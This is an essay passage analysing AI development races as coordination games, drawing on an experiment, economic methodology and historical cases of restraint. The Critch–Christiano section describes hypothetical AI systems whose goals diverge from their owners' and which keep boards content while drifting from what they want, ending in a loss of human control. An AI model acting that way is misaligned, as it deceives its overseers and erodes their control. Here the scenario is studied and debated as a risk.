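There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turned the model of safe and unsafe developers into a game, which 340 people completed online in 2024 and 2025. Each participant played a company competing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

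The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. Only winners faced this risk. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk, p, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. Each pair played with p set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

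Players also earned points in each round. They got 1 each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6. A single round is therefore a deadlock, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. The prize and the setback change this over a whole race, where two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each and two who are always unsafe can expect 68(1 − p) each. Joint safety is worth more once p is above about 13%.

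A player who is always unsafe can expect 121.6(1 − p) against one who is always safe, and the safe player gets 5.4. If players had to make one choice for the entire race, the game would be a deadlock when p is below 13%, a prisoner's dilemma from 13% to 51%, a stag hunt from 51% to 92%, and harmony above that. The pairs with p at 10% would be in a deadlock. The pairs at 60% would be in a stag hunt where each player needs to be at least 68% confident that the other will be safe for safety to be the better choice. The pairs at 90% would also be in a stag hunt, but each player would need only 3% confidence.

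On that reasoning, players should have chosen safe development much more often at 90% than at 60%. But both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time. The 10% group did so 64% of the time. However, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited that group later, and more than two thirds of it came from South Africa, compared with under a quarter of the 60% group. When they adjusted for nationality and other personal differences, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

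One possible explanation is that players could change their choices during the race. Against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe round wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with p at 90%, that round carries only a 10% chance of a setback. This is why Fernández Domingos and Han found that always playing safe is never an equilibrium once players can respond to each other. At 90%, the equilibrium in their analysis is to start safe and then copy the opponent's last move. So the same experiment is a deadlock when viewed as a single round, a stag hunt when fixed choices are compared over the whole race at 90%, and a third kind of game when players can change their choices along the way.

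Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that players would act more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that willingness to gamble would affect their choices. They found no support for either prediction, then looked for other patterns. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had made one, but this may be partly because some pairs were more reckless throughout. In the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for such differences, the estimated effect was less than half as large as in the comparable version of their main analysis and narrowly missed statistical significance.

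The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. The link appeared mainly after rounds in which both players had been safe, and its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis accounted for their first move. Among players who had just been unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how people would have behaved without competition.

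### Who decides, what they believe and who is harmed

Abraham and colleagues assumed that governments set the pace and companies follow. Fudenberg and Koh's players are companies that maximise profits, though they thought their results might also apply to the United States and China. The choice of players matters because the same outcome can be worth different amounts to each. If one American company slows down and another American company wins, the first company's shareholders may lose a lot of money while the country's security hardly changes. Two companies might therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while their government would be happy for both to slow down. The government might still worry about China, but that game has different players.

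Players act on their beliefs about the odds, which may be wrong. Suppose the true probabilities in the illustration are 7% and 10%, but one country thinks they are 2% and 4%. That country will race whatever its rival does. The other country knows the true probabilities, but it races too, because it gets −8.2 by racing and −12.6 by restraining alone. Both then face a 10% risk of catastrophe, even though one of them knows how large the risk is. Convincing the mistaken country of the true probabilities would put both in a stag hunt, where each would also need to believe that the other was convinced before it would restrain. Abraham and colleagues assumed that both countries perceive the risks in the same way, and suggested that later models include differing perceptions.

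Players may also misunderstand the game itself. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the race from the experiment. A model could recall the rules well and still miscalculate its expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or changing the answer format could alter its later choices, although the rules stayed the same. The study tested only particular models and prompts, so its results can't be used to predict what governments would do, but they show that a player's behaviour need not reveal which game it is in.

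Finally, the players may not bear all the harm they cause. A company can lose no more than it owns, however many people a catastrophe kills. If each company in the illustration loses only 20 in a catastrophe, because outsiders with no say in the race bear the rest of the harm, T becomes 7.9, P becomes −0.2 and S becomes −7.0. The probabilities of 7% and 10% then produce a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt.

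The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model likewise count only their own lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to others. A government could try to achieve this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. After an existential catastrophe there might be no court to collect the money, so the government would have to charge companies for the risk in advance. Restraint can also harm outsiders. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh have warned that government intervention to slow AI might mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

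## What counts as a reason to prefer one model

Small differences in the estimated odds can turn one game into another, and nobody can measure those odds, so researchers need other grounds for preferring one model. Economists have faced this problem for much longer. They have many models that contradict one another, and they know that many of the assumptions are false. They have proposed several standards for choosing among models, some of which work better than others for AI.

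### Which assumptions need to be true

Realism, though the most natural standard, can't be the only one, because a model with everything in it would be no easier to understand than the world. Every model in the earlier sections is unrealistic, since real AI companies do not come in identical pairs that make one choice and then stop. In *What is dividing economists?*, the economist Dani Rodrik (2015) compared models to maps, since a cyclist and a driver need different ones, but he thought choosing the right model was considerably harder.

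He answers that a model's assumptions have to be realistic only if they are critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if they were false. The Cato Institute explains this with the minimum wage, which reduces employment if employers have to take the going wage as given but may increase it if they can influence wages. An economist choosing between the two models should therefore find out how much power employers have over wages, and can ignore most of the models' other unrealistic assumptions.

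Which assumptions are critical depends on the question, as Rodrik accepted in *Second thoughts on economics rules* (2018). The payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the example of the two AI companies are invented. Their exact values don't affect which choices are equilibria, because that depends only on the order of the payoffs, but they matter a great deal for how much trust a stag hunt requires. The assumption that the companies meet only once is critical to the conclusion that they will race, because a 60% chance of another round was enough to turn their prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

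Researchers can already check some critical assumptions about AI, such as whether companies can see how far along their rivals are. They can't yet check how much danger a second racer would add or whether the loser of a race would get another round to respond, and both assumptions help distinguish the models.

Sometimes a single observation is the main reason to prefer one model. Mainly Macro's *Economics Rules by Dani Rodrik* (2016) gives an example from recessions. In one family of models, employment falls because workers choose to work less, while in Keynesian models it falls because employers lay people off. If the people losing their jobs are deeply unhappy about it, the Keynesian account is more likely. The post puts more weight on this simple test than on any amount of formal statistical comparison.

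AI companies may race in a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so racing alone doesn't show which model fits. Their response to an offer of a joint halt with inspections would be a better test. They would refuse it in a deadlock, ask for penalties as well in a prisoner's dilemma, and accept it in a stag hunt. However, a leading company might welcome a halt for a different reason, such as keeping smaller competitors behind.

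### Judging a model by its predictions

In the 1950s Milton Friedman argued that economists should not worry about false assumptions about individuals as long as their conclusions about markets were reasonably accurate. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013), in *Economic Models as Analogies*, noted that this defence has become harder to sustain as economists have come to study individual behaviour for its own sake. It is even harder to sustain for a race between two countries, because there is no market in which individual mistakes might cancel out, and the aim is to predict the decisions of the two governments.

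No one can score forecasts of an existential catastrophe against a series of outcomes, but researchers can test smaller predictions. Fernández Domingos and Han, for example, predicted that a higher risk of a setback would make players of the online race game more careful, and they found no support for this.

A defender of the model could reply that strangers playing for £2 are not much like governments. Rodrik would have some sympathy, because he thinks economists rarely reject models, and with good reason, since a model that fails in one place may work in another. But anyone could defend any model this way after any failure. A model's predictive record can count for or against it only if its author says beforehand which situations it covers. According to Gilboa and colleagues, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman once observed that psychologists are careful to specify this, while economists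 tend to find their models useful almost everywhere.

### Conclusions that survive a change of assumptions

A conclusion is robust if it still follows when the doubtful assumptions change. Armstrong and colleagues' claim that information makes a race more dangerous is not fully robust, because it fails for some values of enmity and skill.

Critch's story of automated companies looks like a success by this standard, since all three versions end the same way. In the third version, regulators respond by demanding fuller reports from the companies and their banks. Some countries adopt looser rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow or lose influence. Critch compared this to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone who wanders off will rejoin the others and it makes no difference who walks in front. He thought competition worked similarly, because a company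 or country that slows down comes under pressure to catch up.

However, the three versions differ mainly in who automates what, and when. In all of them, the companies' software has goals that nobody fully understands, governments fail to keep control, and nobody negotiates a way out. A critic who doubts one of these assumptions learns little from three stories that share it. Critch also suggested that if readers find the stories easy to imagine, it is probably because the market forces seem realistic. That may be so, but a story can be easy to imagine without being likely.

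### Models as cases

Gilboa and colleagues proposed that economists often use a model as a case to compare with a real problem, rather than as a general rule. A rule such as "competitors always race" covers everything in its domain, so a counterexample refutes it. A case is a single instance from a market, a laboratory or a thought experiment. Their main example is George Akerlof's model of the used car market, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and trade may stop altogether. Akerlof was not describing any actual market, so an economist who studies one must judge how closely its buyers and sellers resemble those in his model.

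If models are used as cases to compare with a real situation, a theory and an experiment can disagree and both remain useful. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. If players care only about money, the first should offer almost nothing and the second should accept. An experiment that turns out differently would refute this theory as a general rule. But the theory would still describe one possible case and the experiment another, and someone predicting a real negotiation would have to judge which case the negotiation resembles more. The answer may depend on who is negotiating, how much money is involved and how long they have to decide.

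On this view, AI development may resemble a prisoner's dilemma when two companies compete for customers and a stag hunt when their governments discuss a shared danger, so nobody has to decide whether it is a prisoner's dilemma. Shah's objection to the nuclear analogy was also about similarity. He accepted that the nuclear race had happened but argued that it differed from AI development in the respect that mattered, because a bomb doesn't destroy the country that uses it.

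The weakness of the approach is that a case cannot be wrong. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledged that the approach yields testable predictions only if a researcher commits to how to measure similarity and how to turn it into a forecast, which economic theorists seldom do. Theorists also have an incentive to see their models everywhere, since each new application makes a model more popular and cannot refute it. Simple models benefit most. Students who know Michael Spence's model of workers who use education to show their ability can apply it to a lawyer who signs a long lease, or even to a peacock's tail, and a more realistic account of education would make those likenesses harder to spot. So the ease with which people apply the prisoner's dilemma to AI is poor evidence that it fits, and ten papers that derive a race from the same payoffs are hardly better evidence than one.

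Wording can also change a judgement of similarity. Few people would say that they maximise a utility function, but many would say that their preferences are consistent, even though the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent in simple settings. Similarly, a company that "values a catastrophe at the price of its own shares" sounds monstrous and a company with limited liability sounds ordinary, though both descriptions can give the same payoffs in a model.

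A model can also be useful without closely resembling what it describes. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, argued that a theory can expose weaknesses in an argument even when it doesn't help make predictions. For example, a very crude model was enough to show that the 50% figure in Hunter Ash's claim about the probability of doom depends on doom being no worse than winning is good. This holds whether or not the model describes the real race.

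### Counting cases for and against a model

A record of past cases can compare two models if each predicts how often people will restrain themselves. Suppose the first predicts successful restraint in 60% of cases and the second in 20%. A success is then three times as probable under the first model (60 ÷ 20), and a failure is half as probable (40 ÷ 80). If the cases are independent, the likelihood ratio for the whole record comes from multiplying these together. Four successes and six failures give

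3⁴ × (1/2)⁶ = 81/64, or about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the first model

This is almost no evidence. But suppose another researcher looks at the same ten cases and counts two of the failures as successes, perhaps because an agreement that eventually collapsed had held for twenty years. The ratio becomes 3⁶ × (1/2)⁴, or about 46 to 1 for the first model. If she instead counts two of the original successes as failures, perhaps because the parties had lost interest in the technology anyway, it becomes about 28 to 1 for the second. Reclassifying one case multiplies or divides the ratio by six. How researchers classify a few ambiguous cases can therefore matter more than the rest of the record, and many real attempts at restraint are hard to classify.

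One remedy is to allow for mistakes in classification. If researchers put a case in the wrong category 20% of the time, the first model predicts recorded successes in 56% of cases and the second in 32%. Six recorded successes in ten cases then favour the first model by 5 to 1 instead of 46 to 1, and two recorded successes favour the second by about 11 to 1 instead of 28 to 1.

Counting related cases separately also exaggerates the evidence. If three of the six successes were agreements between the same two countries and should count as one, the record would shrink to four successes and four failures, and the ratio would again be about 5 to 1. Both models may also be wrong. With the original four successes, a third model that predicts restraint in 40% of cases does more than twice as well as either, though its fit is weaker evidence if somebody chose the 40% after seeing the record.

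### Giving each model a weight

Several models may pass all these tests. Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni (2018), in *Modeling model selection in model pluralism*, turned Rodrik's informal method of choosing a model into a formal procedure, and Rodrik agreed with them that it might leave too many models. He thought the remaining models would still be useful because they let people agree on what they disagree about.

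Someone who needs a single estimate of the risk can then give each model a probability and average the results. Suppose catastrophe has a probability of 2% under one model and 40% under another. A person who gives the first model 90% arrives at

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

A person who gives it a weight of 30% arrives at 28.6%. They agree about what each model implies, so their estimates differ only because they weight the models differently.

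The first person would be wrong to report only the 2% risk from the model she prefers, because more than two thirds of her 5.8% estimate comes from the model she thinks is probably wrong. If she has time to improve only one of the two models' figures, she should usually work on the 40%. Halving it would lower her estimate to 3.8%, while halving the 2% would lower it only to 4.9%.

The weights can depend on the record of cases. Suppose the model with the 2% risk is the one that predicts restraint in 60% of cases, and somebody thinks the two models equally likely before looking at the record:

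| Successes in ten cases | Likelihood ratio | Estimated risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 to 1 for the second model | 39% |
| 3 | 4.7 to 1 for the second model | 33% |
| 4 | 1.3 to 1 for the first model | 19% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 for the first model | 6% |
| 6 | 46 to 1 for the first model | 3% |

Changing the classification of two cases can thus move an estimate of 19% to 3% or to 39%.

Averaging is appropriate when one model is right and nobody knows which. But sometimes several models each describe part of what is happening. Rodrik thinks, for example, that economists can explain rising inequality in the United States only by combining models of trade, technology and institutions. AI companies might likewise be in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments are in a stag hunt. The risk would then depend on how the two games affect each other, for instance on whether the governments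 could trust each other enough to penalise companies that race. An average of the two models would leave out this interaction.

### Critch and Christiano on the automated companies

Critch published his story in March 2021, and Paul Christiano disputed it in the comments, though they agreed on a good deal. Christiano accepted that people's ability to make mutually beneficial deals matters in almost any story about existential risk, and that competition would lead companies to produce and invest a great deal. Critch accepted that better alignment would help, and said he did not see cooperation as the whole problem.

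They disagreed about the companies' owners. Christiano argued that a company whose software did what its shareholders wanted could automate everything, trade with other automated companies, produce as efficiently as any of them, and still give its shareholders the proceeds. If disaster was approaching, an automated chief executive could explain the danger to the board. Nothing like this happens in the story, so Christiano concluded that the software must be misaligned, and that solving the alignment of individual systems would basically prevent the ending.

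Critch replied that the board would already have given up those conversations. In his account, the automated chief executive consults the board regularly at first, but this slows the company down. The board then tells it to stop asking, even though it may warn them that its decisions will suit them less well. Every board wishes the other boards would stop giving this instruction, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as an obstacle. Christiano was not persuaded. He saw software that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they really want as a central example of misalignment.

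Critch and Christiano's disagreement was partly about the word "alignment". Critch wanted to treat alignment as a matter of degree, with each board giving up a little at a time. Christiano didn't object to that, but still thought the systems in the story were very misaligned.

They also disagreed about how much a company or country would lose by looking after people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. He imagined saving 95% of his income while everyone else saved 99%, and estimated that his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the fall is nearer a third, which helps his argument. But the result depends heavily on the rate. Christiano put the present world average at only 25%, and people who kept saving at that rate while their competitors saved everything would end up, by the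 same arithmetic, with about a thousandth of their original share.

Critch answered that a group devoted to efficiency could emerge inside one country and make it more productive, and rival countries would then copy it. Christiano asked why such a group would outcompete people who cared about human welfare but also invested. He wanted a concrete example, such as how American and Chinese manufacturers of the same product would cooperate better than their governments could, and why competition would favour the firms that did so. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would normally be worse off.

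When another commenter made the same complaint about misalignment, Critch asked for a decision by a single system in the story that showed it. He also said he would change his advice that additional researchers should work on bargaining if he saw evidence that the largest technology companies had stopped trying to make their systems do what they want. Christiano answered that the companies in the story are trying and failing. Neither man asked for a count of historical cases. They also discussed how reliable AI has to be before companies deploy it, but agreed that they would probably not settle the matter there. Critch mentioned that confidentiality agreements covered much of the relevant information.

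Carl Shulman, a co-author of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, argued that governments would step in even if company boards did not. He noted that the leading powers are few enough to bargain and already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, governments would know what was coming, and he expected them to respond as they had to the danger of nuclear war, with more urgency than they have shown over climate change. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom on safety and cause human extinction this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at most at about 3%.

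In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, after allowing for the chance that alignment succeeds. His estimate is of lost value, so it can't be compared directly with Critch's estimate of extinction risk, but they seem to have disagreed more about the model than about whether the danger was serious.

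Shah compared Critch's story with a similar one by Christiano and thought that each needed both an alignment failure and a coordination failure. He wrote that if either were removed, the story would no longer seem very plausible, and Critch agreed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment fails and, if it does, a 40% chance that people fail to coordinate a response. The risk is 12%, and halving either probability would halve it. It is then much more useful to ask which failure would be easier to prevent than to ask which is the real cause.

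The models still differ about a world in which AI systems reliably do what their owners want. Christiano's view implies that Critch's disaster would be very unlikely in that world, while Critch expected boards to trade away that reliability under pressure. Researchers could look for signs of this well before any catastrophe by checking whether boards give up reviews they would prefer to keep, and whether they try to agree with competitors to restore them.

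### When calling it a race helps to start one

During the exchange, Critch said that some beliefs are self-fulfilling, including beliefs about whether others will cooperate. He thought it plausible that improving people's beliefs could do harm if it encouraged them to defect, though he called this more of a hedge than a firm view. If he is right, a model's effects on the people who hear about it may be one reason to prefer it.

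The stag hunt with the deer and the hare shows this effect. Each hunter needs to be 75% confident that the other will hunt the deer before doing so too. If both are 80% confident, both hunt the deer. If constant talk of a race for hares reduces their confidence to 70%, both chase hares, as the talk predicted. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same talk would not change the players' choices.

One reply is that this confuses truth with usefulness, since a claim can be dangerous to repeat and still be true. The reply is right about which game the parties are in, because the ranking of their payoffs depends on what they want and how dangerous the technology is. Talk might change what they want, for instance by making them mind losing more, but their payoffs at any given time would still be a matter of fact.

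The reply is less convincing when the claim is a prediction that the parties *will* race. In a stag hunt, whether that prediction comes true may depend on how many people believe it, so evidence about the payoffs can't settle it. A researcher can avoid this problem by describing both equilibria and how much the parties must trust each other to hold back. This is more accurate than predicting a race, and less likely to cause one.

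Encouraging trust conflicts with accuracy if a researcher calls a game a stag hunt when the evidence points to a prisoner's dilemma. One side may believe her and show restraint alone, which is the worst outcome for it. According to the publisher's summary of Rodrik's *Economics Rules* (2015), ideology and political preferences often replace analysis when economists choose models, and a preference for peaceful conclusions would be open to the same criticism. It would also defeat its own purpose, because if an adviser would call the game a stag hunt whatever the evidence, her report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a government that knows this has no reason to trust its rival any more than before.

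## Past attempts at restraint as evidence about coordination

Past cases can greatly change which model of coordination someone favors, but only if those cases resemble AI development in whatever made them succeed or fail. Shah and Shlegeris both argued from past cases and sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same one.

### How an analogy carries an outcome forward

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong gave historical analogies a simple form. If a past event had features X and Y, and the present situation has X, then the present situation probably has Y too, or soon will. The inference is only as good as the causal link between X and Y. Someone who predicts that states will fail to control AI because they failed to control the atomic bomb in 1946 has to identify what caused that failure and show that the same cause applies to AI. Showing that both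 technologies are powerful and have military uses isn't enough, because states have kept some agreements about other technologies like that.

Khong studied the American decision to send ground troops to Vietnam in 1965. Many officials compared Vietnam with Korea, where American troops had helped to push back a communist invasion. George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that South Korea had a stable government and was invaded by an army from across its border, while South Vietnam had a shaky government and faced an insurgency. He did not persuade his colleagues. Khong found that policymakers tended to choose historical cases that superficially resembled the present and then to interpret new information to fit those cases.

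He also distinguished between different uses of an analogy, such as showing how much is at stake, recommending a policy and predicting whether the policy will work. A case can be good for one of these and useless for another. Hiroshima may be a fair guide to how much a new technology can matter and still be very little help in predicting whether an AI treaty would hold.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised decision-makers to write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming before comparing their situation to a past case, and then to list the differences as well as the similarities. One of their examples was the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of the disease, officials thought of the 1918 pandemic and set out to vaccinate the whole country, but no pandemic came. During the planning, Russell Alexander,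 a public health professor, had asked what further evidence would change his colleagues' minds. Neustadt and May recommended asking the same question about any presumption.

A proposed cause can also be tested against a case where it was present but the outcome was different. If control of the bomb failed in 1946 because having one was so valuable, we need to explain why countries signed nuclear treaties in the 1960s, when having one was still very valuable.

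The coordination models suggest which features of past attempts at restraint to compare. An actor defects by racing while others restrain themselves. The size of the prize and the defector's share of the harm determine the payoffs. The number of actors and their ability to check on each other affect how much each can trust the rest, and a warning can change what they all believe about the danger.

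| Case | Prize for defecting | Who bears the harm | Actors | Can others check? | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Potentially everyone | Two at first, nine now | Tests, yes; research, poorly | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | The target, perhaps the user | A few states | Hardly | Little |
| Early genetic engineering | Publishing first | Laboratory staff, then the public | Hundreds of scientists | Mostly, through journals and funders | Theoretical |
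| Ozone-destroying gases | Small once substitutes existed | Everyone | A few large producers, many users | Yes, by sampling the air | Ozone hole, 1985 |
| Cars and aircraft | Lower costs, earlier sales | Customers and bystanders | Many car makers, two large aircraft makers | Yes, by inspection | Frequent crashes |
| Human cloning | Small | The child and its mother | Any well-equipped clinic | Partly | Failures in animals |
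| Advanced AI | Potentially enormous | Potentially everyone | A handful of companies, two leading states | Poorly so far | Several incidents in 2026 |

### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, no country could veto its own punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls began. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

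The failure of the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on nuclear disarmament looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side wanted the bomb whatever the other did. It could also be a stag hunt that failed for lack of trust, since two parties who would both disarm if they were sure of each other would be expected to quarrel about who should disarm first. Or it might have been a deadlock, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in 1945 and perhaps no offer would have stopped it. All three models predict the failure about equally well, so it gives little reason to choose one over the others. Evidence about what Stalin or Truman would have accepted would be more useful.

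In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. The ban thus covered roughly what each side could verify, as we would expect in a stag hunt. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but even now only nine do.

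A pessimist sees the treaties as agreements to give up what the parties hardly wanted. The superpowers kept testing underground, and the world's stock of warheads grew until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Shlegeris said he would consider nuclear weapons less of a failure if countries had agreed never to threaten a first strike. He cited Daniel Ellsberg, a former American war planner, for the claim that the United States had secretly made many such threats. Whether the nuclear record is a success therefore depends on whether one measures it by wars, nuclear states, warheads or threats.

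Even if the treaties worked, they may not tell us much about AI. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) lists four things that stabilised the nuclear rivalry and that an AI race lacks. A country hit by a first strike could still retaliate, while a country that loses a race to superintelligence might be unable to respond. Nuclear tests leave traces that others can detect. Diplomats had decades to build institutions. And the fear that an enemy will strike back deters people more than the fear that their own creation might turn on them, because whether AI would do so is uncertain and disputed.

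The first of these differences, like Katzke and Futerman's argument, matters most if AI improves suddenly. The second is partly a choice. act65 thought that monitoring computing power could do for AI what seismometers did for nuclear tests.

act65 also contrasts AI with fishing and climate change, arguing that these begin as prisoner's dilemmas but turn into stag hunts as the damage mounts, because nobody profits from an overfished sea. The advantage of leading in AI doesn't shrink in this way. The contrast probably makes fishing look easier to coordinate than it is. Canada closed its Newfoundland cod fishery in 1992, after the stock had already collapsed, so even where visible damage changes the game, it can come too late. act65 accepts that an AI race could still become a stag hunt if the racers came to believe that racing would make them lose control of what they built. In the earlier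 illustration, this corresponds to a higher probability of catastrophe when one country races alone.

### Biological weapons and biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992.

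The Soviet Union could violate the Biological Weapons Convention undetected, and it did so on a huge scale. A pessimist would see this as a pure case of the prisoner's dilemma. But the United States had begun closing its own offensive programme in 1969, before there was a treaty and without waiting for a Soviet promise. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would have kept the programme. The United States probably gave it up because biological weapons added little to the power of a country that already had nuclear weapons, so restraint was its best choice whatever the Soviet Union did.

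The Soviet side could also be coded differently. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had stopped. If that belief drove the programme, the Soviet Union may have been in a stag hunt without assurance that the United States was complying. Inspections alone might then have saved the treaty, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would have had to be backed by penalties.

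Biologists themselves have a better record of restraint. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows, they all did. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules. This fits a stag hunt, in which scientists who shared a worry needed only to hear that the others would hold back too.

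An opponent would point out that the moratorium lasted less than a year, that laboratory staff would have been the first to catch anything dangerous, and that the scientists hoped to keep politicians from writing stricter rules. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work on strains of bird flu that could spread between ferrets. They extended it to a year and then resumed the work.

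In the podcast, Shah offered biosecurity as a success, and Shlegeris answered that if the world handled AI as well as it had handled biosecurity, "there's no way we're okay". Shah meant coordination among researchers, which he found surprisingly good. He guessed that the vast majority of them were on board with doing the right thing, and that regulation might be needed for the last 1%.

Shlegeris agreed that 99% of synthetic biologists think it would be bad if everyone died, but thought that well under half would say it is bad to do really dangerous research. In his view, sloppy rules had been good enough in biology because hardly anyone has a reason to kill everyone. A company can build dangerous AI without wanting anyone dead, because it can make money from the system until something goes wrong. The two men offered to bet on what biologists believe. A survey could settle that bet, but it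 wouldn't show whether biology is a fair comparison when the incentive to defect is so different.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%.

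The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gave much of the credit to a rule that bans trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Once enough countries had joined, staying out meant losing markets. In effect, the negotiators used the trade ban, along with money from rich countries to help poor ones take part, to turn what might have been a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Cheating is also hard to hide. When emissions of one banned gas rose after 2012, scientists used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

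However, American officials had estimated that cutting CFCs would repay the United States many times over even if no other country did the same. For the United States, at least, this was a game in which restraint is always best, so it is weak evidence of how countries behave when restraint is expensive.

Restraint under the ozone treaty was cheap because chemical companies found substitutes. The equivalent for AI would be the "competitive" alignment techniques to which Shah and Shlegeris both gave roughly a 30% chance. The treaty is a good precedent for that scenario, but they disagreed about the other 70%, in which AI developers have no such substitute.

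### Cars and aircraft

Shlegeris said he could think of few cases where businesses sold products that differed in danger and customers successfully chose the safe ones. Shah replied that customers don't usually have to, because regulation forces every producer to be safe, as with cars and aircraft. US road deaths per mile have fallen by about three quarters since Congress introduced federal safety standards in 1966. If the manufacturers were in a prisoner's dilemma, regulation made them cooperate on safety.

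Shah asked why countries with laxer rules for cars and planes had not gained the massive advantage that Shlegeris expected from unregulated AI. Shlegeris replied that cars in poor countries are much less safe. He added that much of the cost of safety goes into the design, so once a company has a safe design, using it in every plane costs little more. And because there are only two big manufacturers of airliners, everybody gets the safer planes.

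Not all of those answers count against Shah. If only a few companies can build the most advanced AI and each can copy a safety technique into every system it sells, AI would resemble aircraft in the ways Shlegeris thought important. But both men expected more companies than that in the industry.

Competition undermined aviation safety in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing rushed to develop the plane to compete with a new Airbus, and played down a new flight-control system so that airlines would not have to retrain their pilots in simulators. Two crashes killed 346 people. An optimist can reply that regulators around the world then grounded the plane for well over a year. Both readings assume that people survive the accident and can learn from it, which may not hold for an existential catastrophe.

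Shah's other example was Waymo, which he believed had been slower than its rivals to deploy self-driving cars because of safety concerns. Shlegeris called this "interesting and slightly persuasive". It is less persuasive because caution is also good business when one accident can put a company out of business. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a competitor, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco who had already been struck by another car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

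The head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, has used the aviation comparison for a different purpose, which in Khong's terms is to recommend a policy. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that outside experts test powerful models before release, as they do aircraft, and that governments be able to block any that fail. The policy may be sensible, but the comparison is not evidence that competing governments will adopt it.

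### Technologies that nobody develops

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. No one has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. An optimist could cite this as a case where shared disapproval has maintained worldwide restraint with hardly any inspection.

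One objection is that there was little to gain from cloning people. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a clinic that tried the same with people would have risked prison for a tiny market. Disapproval can also fail to restrain people. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, despite near-universal opposition among his colleagues. A court jailed him for three years. One defector in gene editing endangers a few children, but one defector with a sufficiently dangerous AI system might endanger everyone.

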